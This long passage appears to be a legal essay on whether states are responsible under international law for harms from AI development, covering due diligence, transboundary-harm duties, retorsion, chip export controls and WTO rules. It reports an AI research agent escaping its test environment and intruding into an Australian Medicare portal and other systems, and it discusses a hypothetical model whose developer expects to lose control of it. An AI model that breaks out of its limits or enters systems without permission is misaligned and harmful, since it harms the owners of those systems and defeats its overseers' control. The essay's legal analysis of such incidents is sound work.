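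Australia has been more favourable to the duty but has not clearly called it binding. Its 2017 position was that a state, because it has sovereignty over its territory, has a responsibility to ensure that nobody uses that territory to harm other states. A state that knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so. Governments use "should" for voluntary norms, though the reference to sovereignty suggests a legal duty. In July 2026, the *Australian Statement on International Law* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, repeated that existing international law applies to state conduct in cyberspace, which both sides of this argument accept. To bring a claim, Australia would have to say more plainly that the duty is law, and would then have to meet the same standard when an Australian company's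 AI agent damages someone else's systems.

### The International Law Commission's new project

In 2025, the International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme and appointed Ridings special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports for debate. In her 2024 proposal, Ridings wrote that the legal nature, scope and content of the duty were poorly defined. She listed the development of artificial intelligence among the new fields where due diligence is relevant, but did not set out what the duty would require there.

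Ridings's first report, which UNIDIR dates to April 2026, is mostly preparatory. It reviews the history of due diligence since the nineteenth century and the Commission's earlier work. Ridings acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence is unclear, and considered it premature to decide whether it is a primary obligation or part of the secondary rules on responsibility. She proposed to look for elements common to general international law and to special fields, potentially including cyberspace.

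The Commission debated the report in July. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, agreed that it was too early to decide, although he noted that most states in the ICJ's climate proceedings had linked due diligence to primary obligations. He also warned against simply copying the detailed rules of environmental law into other fields. The International Law Association, a private scholarly body, had ended its study group without finding a workable method for comparing the fields.

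Expert opinion has been moving closer to Kenny's view. In a February lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) described a shift over several decades from treating due diligence as an obligation in itself to treating it as a standard attached to other obligations. She also raised the possibility that the ICJ's climate opinion had reopened the question. The International Law Commission is unlikely to settle it soon. Its guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*, lists the final outcome as work in progress, and its work on state responsibility, which was on its first list of topics in 1949, took until 2001 to finish.

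### American territory and Australian rights

If the duty does bind the United States, the simplest part of Australia's claim is the first, that someone used American territory. OpenAI is an American company, and this part is met if its researchers or the servers running the agent were in the United States. If the researchers were in California and the cloud servers in another country, that country might owe a duty too, but it would probably have known even less about what was running there.

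It is harder to say whether the intrusion was contrary to Australia's rights. The duty to respect sovereignty binds states, so a private company does not, strictly speaking, breach it. If due diligence covered only acts that were already internationally wrongful, it would almost never apply to private hackers, who are the main reason to have it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* avoids this result by applying the duty to acts that would have been unlawful if the host state had carried them out.

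Under that test, an Australian due diligence claim based on sovereignty again depends on the disputed question of whether the Medicare intrusion would violate sovereignty if a state carried it out. If Britain is right that no separate sovereignty rule applies, the claim would fail, however much the United States knew.

OpenAI's lack of intent to cause the intrusion probably does not defeat the claim. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that drifted from a private smelter into the United States, although nobody at the smelter was trying to damage American farms. The host state's responsibility depends on whether it tolerated conduct that infringed another state's rights. An accident would fall outside the duty only if the right in question protects against deliberate acts alone.

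Australia may also have to show that the harm was serious. The Tallinn experts required "serious adverse consequences", and the Dutch government takes a similar position, though neither requires physical damage. The ICJ did not need to set a threshold in *Corfu Channel*, where sailors had died. Oyarzábal reports that several states in the climate proceedings wanted no significance threshold.

A threshold of harm makes sense if the duty covers everything that leaves a country's networks, because otherwise every state would be in breach many times a day. The Medicare intrusion looks too minor to meet such a threshold, since there is no sign that the agent saw patient records or damaged anything. Australia could point to the cost of investigating and to the targeting of a government health agency, but this is much less serious than the crippling of two destroyers in the Corfu Channel case. This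 part of the claim would be much stronger if the agent had taken the medical histories of millions of people or stopped payments to pharmacies.

### What the United States knew, and what it should have known

The claim is weakest on knowledge. OpenAI did not discover the intrusion of 18 June until 11 August, after it had ended, and nothing in the published accounts shows that any American official knew before OpenAI did. If no official knew of the intrusion while it was under way, the government could not have stopped it.

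Australia would therefore have to argue constructive knowledge, meaning that the United States ought to have known. *Corfu Channel* gives this argument only limited support. The Court mentioned the possibility that a state "ought to have known", but it found that Albania actually knew. Ridings noticed that "knowingly" in the English version of the famous sentence has no equivalent in the French. A lawyer could use the French text to argue for a lower standard, but one missing adverb is weak grounds for holding a government responsible for something it did not know.

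Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely. He argues that diligence has historically included the vigilance expected of good government, and that a state with greater technological capability should be expected to know more. This would hold the United States to a higher standard, since it has more technical expertise on AI than almost any other government.

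But even a vigilant government needs some warning sign, and few were public by June. The takeover of the German website was not yet public, and the Hugging Face break-in had not happened. By Stone's account, employees warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly, but this concerns what the company knew, and a company's knowledge does not automatically count as the government's. Australia would have a stronger case if the warnings had reached a federal agency. It would also have a stronger case if security staff at the US Department of Education, in a role like that of the Albanian look-outs, had traced the agents' failed attempt on the department's website to OpenAI before 18 June.

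Experts disagree about whether a state must look for such signs. Okwori argues that a duty to monitor networks is the most important step in preventing cyber harm, since a state cannot stop harm it has not detected. She acknowledges that monitoring raises privacy problems and that poorer states may not be able to afford it. The 2021 expert group did not impose a duty to monitor all activity on a state's territory.

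Without a duty to monitor its territory, a government has a perverse incentive not to look. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case partly because it watched its coast so closely, and knowledge would have been harder to prove against a state with no look-outs. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government could require them to report escapes by their agents without putting the whole internet under surveillance. A court that hesitated to require general surveillance might still regard a reporting rule as ordinary care, although no court has decided this.

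Australia can also ask questions before it accuses anyone. The ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* that when an unlawful act occurs on a state's territory, others may ask that state to explain it, and the state cannot evade the request by pleading ignorance. The state may also have to disclose, up to a point, what its own inquiries found. Australia could ask when federal agencies first learned of the intrusion and what they did next. If officials knew in August and said nothing until OpenAI's email of 10 September, Australia could argue that they failed in a duty to warn, as Albania did in *Corfu Channel*. The analogy would be imperfect, because the intrusion was already over and a warning could only have helped Australia secure its systems and limit further loss.

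### After the first escapes

The United States has known since September that OpenAI's agents entered systems in Australia and Germany without permission, so it can no longer claim the same ignorance about future incidents. The legal effect of this knowledge depends on how specific it must be. The 2021 report concerns a wrongful act already under way, and on that approach the United States would need to know about the next intrusion itself. In *Bosnian Genocide*, by contrast, the duty to prevent arose once Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But that duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court declined to generalise from it.

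*Corfu Channel* offers some support for the wider approach. Albania had to warn ships as soon as it knew about the mines and had time to act, even though no ship had yet been hit. An agent with weak safeguards and live internet access could be a comparable ongoing hazard. The United States could respond that a moored mine is designed to destroy ships, whereas most AI agents finish their work without breaking into anything. General awareness that agents sometimes escape is probably not enough to trigger the duty, any more than a government's general awareness that it has some hackers on its territory. Australia's argument would be much stronger if American officials knew that a particular company was still running the same kind of experiment, with the same weak controls, after an earlier escape.

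The United States clearly has the capacity to act, since it can investigate and prosecute companies on its soil and pass laws. A gap in its present law would not be a defence. Feasible measures might include requiring companies to isolate their test agents from the live internet and to report escapes within days so that officials can warn the victims, though due diligence would not oblige it to choose these particular measures. OpenAI has already blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so the United States could argue that a further order to OpenAI was unnecessary. That argument would not cover another company whose agents still had such access.

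Australia could strengthen its position now by formally notifying the United States of the intrusion and asking how it will prevent another. The notice would establish when the United States learned of the problem, and a second intrusion would be harder to excuse if officials had done nothing in between. Under the 2021 report, though, a notice does not by itself make the recipient responsible for the act. If the second intrusion were as minor as the first, Australia would still have to overcome the argument that the harm was not serious enough.

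## Whether reckless development is unlawful before it does harm

Australia's claim concerns an intrusion that has already happened, whereas the training case involves no harm yet. Other states can therefore take countermeasures only if the host state is already breaking a rule by letting the training continue. The rule most likely to help them is the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. This duty is closely related to the obligation in *Corfu Channel*, but it developed mainly through pollution disputes, where judges and lawyers had to work out what a state owes its neighbours before any damage occurs.

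### A smelter and two pulp mills

The duty goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over a lead and zinc smelter in British Columbia about eleven kilometres north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The arbitrators stated that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. This applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury was clear and convincing.

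The tribunal awarded compensation for past damage and also set rules for the smelter's future operation, including emission limits that varied with the weather. An international tribunal can therefore order precautions against future harm. But the two governments had asked for such rules in the treaty that set up the arbitration, and by then fumes had been crossing the border for years.

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 under a treaty about the river that forms their border, after Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank. The ICJ held in 2010 that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It added that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment, a study of likely effects, when an industrial project could do significant harm across a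 border.

Argentina won only part of its case. The Court found that Uruguay had breached the treaty by authorising the mills before giving the required notice. But Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river, so the Court found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy. A government that complained about a training run could likewise get a ruling that the host state should have notified it, but no order to stop the run.

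### The Commission's articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains the fullest statement of the duty. The articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. They are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they match custom. The General Assembly "took note" of them, as Pemmaraju (2023) recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, and in 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them.

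The Commission defined risk as the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the size of the damage. The definition includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious or substantial. A one per cent chance that a model escapes and shuts down hospitals in several countries would probably meet the definition, but the same chance that it escapes and briefly disrupts a few foreign websites probably would not. The Commission gave no formula and no minimum probability for disasters, so the definition is least helpful for extreme dangers whose probability nobody can estimate.

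Risk is also judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an activity can be risky even if the company running it believes it is safe. An activity that was safe at the start can come within the articles later. The Commission gives the example of a sound reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and adds that new scientific knowledge can reveal a hidden weakness in a structure. The test results in the training case are knowledge of this kind, so the host state has to reconsider the project once it has read them, even if nobody could have called the project hazardous when it began.

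The host state must then require prior authorisation for the activity and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. This requirement also applies to projects already running, although the state may give the operator time to comply. If the operator violates the terms of the authorisation, the state must act, and withdraw the authorisation if necessary.

The later steps involve other governments. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require a host state whose assessment shows a risk to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information. The host state must then wait up to six months for their response before it authorises the activity. Any of these states can ask for consultations on preventive measures. A state that has not been notified can demand notice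 if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, and the host state may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period while the two sides talk.

These rules have a large gap for AI. The host state may withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides what it can. Governments and companies could claim that almost everything about a frontier model fits one of those two exceptions.

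The International Law Commission also said that affected states cannot veto an activity. If consultations fail, the host state may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. If the host state breaches its duty to prevent harm, the activity itself does not become unlawful. Even if the complaining state won on every point, the host state could comply by regulating the AI training properly, and would have to stop it only if no lesser measure was adequate.

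### Whether AI does physical harm

Under Article 1, the harm must come about through the "physical consequences" of the activity. The Commission mainly wanted to exclude damage from monetary or social policy, such as a devaluation that ruins a neighbour's exporters. But according to its commentary, the activity must also have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the explosives will blow up by accident but not the risk of a war, because storing weapons does not mean that anyone will fire them.

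A host state would argue that a training run is computation, and that the danger other governments worry about comes from information, not from physical hazards such as a server fire. The complaining state could reply that an escaped system might shut down a power grid or open the gates of a dam, and that the articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. The damage would then be physical, but it is less clear that it would result from a physical quality of the training.

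The weapons stockpile example helps the complaining state more. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack is like a government that decides to fire its weapons. A model that escapes its developer's control without anyone's instruction is more like an accidental explosion, because the danger comes from the properties of the thing itself. In a June 2001 draft, the International Law Commission (2001) required the harm to arise "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision". Neither phrase is in the final commentary. A lawyer could argue that the Commission meant to widen the test by dropping them, although it may only have been shortening an awkward sentence.

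On this reading, the articles would cover an escaped system that damages machinery or kills people. They would probably not cover a market crash, a manipulated election or the copying of files, so the Medicare intrusion would fall outside them. The limit may not apply to customary law, because the Commission adopted it to keep its topic manageable, and *Corfu Channel* does not confine a state's duties to one kind of damage.

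### What the Court said about climate change

The ICJ's advisory opinion of July 2025 is the most important recent authority on prevention. The Court stated that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm arises even "where no harm has yet been caused", if there is a risk of it. Like the Commission, it assessed risk by considering probability and severity together, and it held that the required care rises with both.

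The Court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because it considered the risk "indisputably established", relying on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Frontier AI has no comparable body of agreed findings, so a host state could accept that it owes some diligence but deny that it owes the stringent kind.

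However, uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting. The Court agreed with an earlier ruling by a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". States must also actively look for the scientific information they need. If a developer's own tests show that it will not be able to control its system, that is surely a plausible indication of risk, and the host state in the training case has read the test results.

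The Court confirmed that a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate private polluters. In *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Christina Voigt calls this "regulatory due diligence". She argues that due diligence is no longer a soft standard because the Court has given it definite content, including enforcement, risk assessment and consultation. Voigt was lead counsel for a conservation body in the proceedings, so she writes as an advocate as well as a scholar.

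The Court also held that the duties to protect the climate and the rest of the environment are obligations *erga omnes*, owed to the international community as a whole. It reasoned that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore demand that a breach stop, but only an injured state can claim reparation for itself.

### Whether the reasoning extends to AI

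The best argument for extending the duty beyond the environment is that the Court says it derived the duty from a general no-harm principle. It says this in the United Nations text, where it cites *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines. If the principle is general, pollution is only one application of it. *Trail Smelter* also referred to injury to "properties or persons", and the Commission's definition of harm covers persons and property as well as the environment. It would be odd if a state had to prevent a chemical leak that might kill a thousand foreigners but could ignore a software failure that might kill as many.

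But the phrase about the no-harm principle comes from the Court's summary of arguments by states that wanted the duty to cover the climate. In its own conclusions, the Court always referred to the environment. It drew on decades of treaties, judgments and declarations about pollution, and there is no similar practice on AI. Voigt also takes the opinion to mean, as Kenny had argued, that due diligence always needs another duty to attach to. If she is right, a complaining state cannot rely on the host state's carelessness alone.

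The claim that states owe the duty to everyone is even harder to transfer to AI. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, infers that all harm prevention obligations are owed to everyone, including the duties to assess and notify. But she is writing about environmental harm, and the Court relied on the shared interest in the global commons, which does not include one country's power grid. A system that might kill people everywhere would threaten an interest that all states share, but a court would have to extend the reasoning to that interest for the first time.

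A cautious court could extend the duty by analogy to AI accidents that threaten physical destruction abroad, because these most resemble the industrial accidents the duty already covers. It would have much less support for extending the duty to every serious effect of AI.

### When the breach occurs

Even if the duty covers AI, the host state may not have breached it yet. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only when the genocide begins, although the duty arises earlier. If the genocide had never happened, Serbia would not have been responsible for failing to prevent it, however little it had done.

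The Court relied on a general rule in Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The Commission's commentary on that article uses the *Trail Smelter* duty as an example. The ICJ reasoned similarly in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. Czechoslovakia had spent about a year building works to divert the Danube, but the Court treated this as mere preparation and found that the wrongful act began when Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The host state in the training case would argue that it, too, has at most allowed someone to prepare a danger.

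This rule makes sense when a careless state is lucky and causes no harm, since other states then have little to complain about. It works badly when the harm would be irreversible. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma, dissenting in *Pulp Mills*, found the case for prevention especially strong in such situations. If an AI system could do catastrophic damage within hours of escaping, a finding of breach after the escape would come too late to protect anyone.

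The complaining state can partly avoid the rule by relying on procedural duties, which a state can breach before any harm occurs. In 2015, the ICJ held that Costa Rica had violated general international law by building a road along the San Juan River, near its border with Nicaragua, without first carrying out an environmental impact assessment. The court found this violation even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. This may be the most useful precedent for the training case, because the obligation came from customary law and its breach did not depend on damage.

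Under the same judgment, a state must first find out whether a project risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the states that may be affected. But the Court treated Costa Rica's failure to assess as separate from the duty to prevent harm, and did not order Costa Rica to remove the road.

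The 2025 opinion may have removed the difference between the two kinds of duty. Brunnée argues that the earlier judgments wrongly made actual harm seem necessary, and that the Court has now corrected this. She relies on its statement that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to a state, "whether the act causes harm or not". If she is right, a state can breach the duty to prevent by failing to take measures that match the risk, and failing to assess the risk could itself be a breach.

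Her reading is plausible, but the opinion does not settle the point. The sentence she relies on is in a passage about causation and repeats the ordinary rule that damage is not a general condition of responsibility. That rule leaves open whether a particular duty is breached only when an event occurs. The Court did not discuss Article 14 there or say that it was departing from *Bosnian Genocide*. The General Assembly had also asked about states that had already caused significant harm to the climate, so the Court did not need to decide a case without such harm.

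The wording of the duty offers another way around *Bosnian Genocide*. Under the Commission's prevention articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof". A state can fail to minimise a risk long before an accident, just as a driver can break a speed limit without hitting anyone. On this view, the state must avoid the unnecessary danger itself, which already exists in the training case.

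### A comparison with solar geoengineering

The same timing problem has come up over plans to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. The spraying might disrupt monsoons, and if it stopped suddenly after many years, temperatures would jump. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the duty to prevent harm limits this technology before it hurts anyone. On the strictest interpretation she considers, states must give up a technology altogether if it is incompatible with the duty.

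Sulyok concedes that, as of May 2025, no judgment had found a breach of the preventive side of the duty without material harm. She also leaves open whether research requires as much care as deployment. The host state in the training case would rely on both points, and could add that the European Union, the United States and China all fund geoengineering research without openly supporting deployment. The outdoor experiments she describes in Britain and at Harvard ended because of a conflict of interest and disagreements about governance, and she mentions no finding that they were unlawful. Governments do not seem to think that research into a dangerous technology is wrongful in itself.

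But training a frontier model differs from most geoengineering research because it produces the hazardous system itself, which may be able to act before anyone decides to release it. A computer simulation of stratospheric particles cannot cool the planet. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, entered the Medicare portal during internal research. A large training run with live internet access is therefore closer to a full-scale outdoor trial than to a laboratory study. However, a state complaining about AI development would have weaker evidence than one complaining about geoengineering. Sulyok can cite IPCC findings on the effects of suddenly stopping geoengineering, while forecasts of how an AI system might escape and cause mass harm are much more contested.

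### The argument that states must already regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that every state already has a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against grave or irreversible harm.

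They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of the risk, but say that experts generally agree it is above zero, and that the stakes are too high to ignore. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The objection is that a survey of opinion about a whole field is weak evidence about any particular project, and that requiring only a non-zero probability would rule out almost nothing. The tests in the training case are much better evidence because they concern one system.

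Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and so binds states that never agreed to it in a treaty, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope. The ICJ was more cautious in 2025, when it said that a "precautionary approach or principle", where applicable, guides states in fulfilling their duty to prevent harm. This makes precaution part of how a state performs an existing duty, but does not clearly create a new one. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court also held that precaution does not reverse the burden of proof, so the complaining state would still have to prove its case.

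They then extend precaution from the environment to any existential risk to humanity. They have a sensible reason, since people adopted precautionary rules partly to protect themselves. But the best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental degradation and calls for "cost-effective measures". A host state could also claim to be acting with precaution, on the grounds that its company's system will help to cure diseases or that a less careful rival will build the same thing first. Under the principle, governments should not wait for certainty, but that is much less helpful when both action and delay might be dangerous.

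The right to life gives the argument a firmer basis, because human rights treaties require governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated in 2018 that the right extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may violate it even if nobody dies. On that view, a government could breach its duty while a dangerous system was still in training.

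The Committee's statement does not bind states, and China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. These treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints by young people in Portugal against other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The objection about jurisdiction is weaker against a risk of extinction, since a system that could kill everyone also endangers the host state's own people, whom the state would have to protect even if it owed nothing to foreigners under the treaty.

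Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a positive obligation to regulate AI. Even if a court accepted every step of their argument, governments would have wide discretion over how to regulate. A host state with a modest testing or reporting law might claim to have complied, and the obligation would not by itself require it to halt a particular project. Their conclusion is strongest against a government that knows of a specific danger and does nothing, as in the training case.

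### What would have to be proved

A complaining state has a better chance if it starts with a narrow accusation, such as that the host state failed to assess the danger to other countries and notify them of it. It would first have to persuade a court that the customary duties to assess and notify apply to AI projects that threaten physical harm, which no court has yet decided.

The complaining state would then have to prove that the risk was significant. A test showing that the company will lose control of its model is only part of that proof. The state would also need evidence of how the loss of control could cause damage abroad, for example that the model can break into industrial control systems and is running on servers connected to the internet. Without that evidence, the tests might show only that the company is about to produce an unreliable product.

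The host state's knowledge is usually the hardest thing to prove, but in this case its officials have read the company's test results. They might answer that the tests were themselves an assessment, since customary international law largely lets each state decide what an assessment must contain. The complaining state should then ask whether anyone studied the effects on other countries, and whether the government used the results to decide if the training could continue. If the tests revealed a danger to other countries, the failure to notify them becomes easier to prove, because the host state knew of the danger and other governments had to find out for themselves.

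The broader accusation, that the host state should already have stopped or restricted the training, is harder to prove. The complaining state must show that a reasonable government with the same resources would have acted, for example by ordering a pause or cutting the system's internet access. It can cite non-binding standards, which the ICJ accepts as evidence of what diligence requires. The complaining state must also convince the court that a state can breach the duty to prevent before any harm occurs, despite *Bosnian Genocide*.

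If the host state's own defence laboratory runs the project, there is a stronger case that the state knew about the project and controlled it, because the government designed the experiment and can order it to stop. The government is also more likely to invoke national security when other states ask for details. Those states would still have to show that the duty covers AI and that a state can breach it even if no accident occurs.

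Under current law, the host state is arguably in breach if it failed to assess and notify, but the case that it is already in breach for letting the training continue is considerably weaker. A government that relied on either claim to justify countermeasures would be taking a legal risk.

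## Responses that need no legal excuse

A government that cannot prove a breach still has many ways to respond. In the training case, other states can use retorsion against the host state even if the duty to prevent harm turns out not to cover AI, as long as their own treaties allow it.

### Protest, expulsions and entry bans

Protesting breaks no legal obligation, and neither, normally, does publicly naming the state behind a dangerous project. Norway said in 2021 that declaring another state responsible for a cyber operation is an act of retorsion. New Zealand holds that a government may assign "political responsibility" whether or not the operation was unlawful. CCDCOE, the centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*, includes both statements in its collection of state positions.

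A government that accuses another of breaking international law should have evidence to support the accusation, but it has no duty to publish that evidence, according to CCDCOE's *Note on the structure of articles*. Britain, France and Germany are among the states that agree. In the training case, other governments could therefore withhold their evidence if it came from a whistleblower inside the company. In the incident case, OpenAI has admitted the intrusion, and Australia could criticise the United States for lax regulation without accusing it of breaking international law.

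Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state may expel a diplomat at any time without giving reasons. Arresting the diplomat or searching the embassy would breach the convention. Expulsion would be an odd reply to a private company's training run, but it would make more sense if the diplomat's government ran the project in its own defence laboratory.

States are also generally free to refuse entry to foreigners, including an AI company's executives and engineers. The main exceptions come from treaties on free movement and agreements with international organisations. For example, the United States agreed in 1947 to let foreign delegates travel to the UN headquarters in New York. It therefore could not lawfully use a visa ban to keep a delegate from the country where the AI is being developed out of a UN debate on AI.

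States can take such steps together. The Czech Republic holds that joint retorsion is lawful if none of the participants is legally obliged to refrain from it.

### Chip controls and China's replies

The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, as Ganglani (2026) recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. Its latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

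The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. It repealed most of a January 2025 rule, including a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

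China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In April 2025, China had begun requiring export licences for several rare-earth materials, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

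Both governments later suspended some of their controls under a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The chip dispute was still unresolved after Trump and Xi met on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

A ministry's use of the word "countermeasures" does not show what kind of legal response the ministry means. If China withholds goods it never promised to sell, that is retorsion. China's complaint that the American rule contradicts "common understandings" between the two sides also sounds more like an accusation of political bad faith than of a treaty breach.

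Customary law leaves states free to stop trading. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that without a treaty commitment or other specific obligation, a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit. But the United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), prohibits most export restrictions other than duties. It also requires members to treat all other members' trade equally, so a rule that singles out five countries needs a justification. China requested WTO consultations over the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security.

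### How far the security exception reaches

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, the United States has argued that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

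A WTO panel rejected that argument in *Russia: Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide objectively whether an emergency existed, and defined the term to include armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. The panel said Russia could largely define its own security interests, provided it did so in good faith and its measures were a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the definition of an emergency.

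Later panels were stricter. In 2020, a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022, other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States had defended by citing global excess production. They held that an emergency's effect on international relations must be at least comparable in gravity to that of war.

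The same month, another panel considered an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The United States cited China's suppression of freedoms in the city. The panel required something close to a breakdown in relations between the states concerned, but found that trade and cooperation had largely continued.

The United States would struggle to defend its chip controls as a response to an emergency of that kind, because Trump and Xi were meeting on friendly terms in Shenzhen on the day the latest rule took effect. It has a better argument under the clause on military supplies, which covers indirect supply, because armed forces use AI. But this argument is weaker for chips that will run a commercial chatbot.

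A state that restricted chip sales in the training case would find it even harder to rely on Article XXI, because it fears an accident rather than a foreign army. It could argue that the danger had created a crisis, but on the narrower reading it might have to wait until relations had nearly collapsed, and the company might have finished training by then. Article XX has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, which fits the danger better. But the state would have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and governments still dispute how far the exception protects people outside the state that invokes it.

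For now, a state that loses a WTO case may face few consequences. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, so they never became binding. A state that wins still needs authorisation before it can retaliate by breaking its own WTO commitments, and the International Law Commission cites the WTO as an example of a special regime with this requirement. China, which lost a WTO case over earlier rare-earth quotas in 2014, would therefore need an exception of its own if its licences restrict exports.

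### Limits on investment

Customary law gives foreigners no right to invest. A government may stop the host state's AI company from buying a data centre, or forbid its own investors to fund the company. The United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing firms since January 2025.

The legal risk is greater once an investment exists, because many countries have treaties that protect investors against expropriation and unfair treatment. In 2011, India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas access to satellite spectrum, saying its armed forces needed it. Arbitrators held in 2016 that the treaty's security clause covered only the 60 per cent of the spectrum that India had set aside for military use. Similarly, if a government seized a foreign laboratory's entire business because one of its models was dangerous, a security clause might cover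 only part of the seizure.

Older friendship treaties can be stricter than WTO law. When the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, it was still bound by a 1956 friendship treaty that it could end only with a year's notice. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests, whereas the GATT refers to action a state "considers necessary". The ICJ therefore decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary, found that it was not, and held that the embargo violated the treaty. A government planning an AI embargo should check how a treaty's security clause is worded and how soon it can leave the treaty.

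### Excluding a model from the market

A state can set conditions for selling an AI model to its residents, and ban models that do not meet them. Trade law limits this power if the state has promised to open the sector. In Antigua's case against the United States, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that an American ban on online gambling amounted to a quota of zero on a service the United States had agreed to admit. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated domestic betting on horse races the same way.

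A country that banned foreign AI models but left equally dangerous domestic ones on sale would have the same problem. A ban on all models that fail a safety test would be easier to defend. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos and allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. That allowance is useful for AI, where experts disagree about the danger, though a government would still need evidence about the models it banned.

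The European Union has the most developed system for controlling access to its market. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order providers to withdraw them from the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales.

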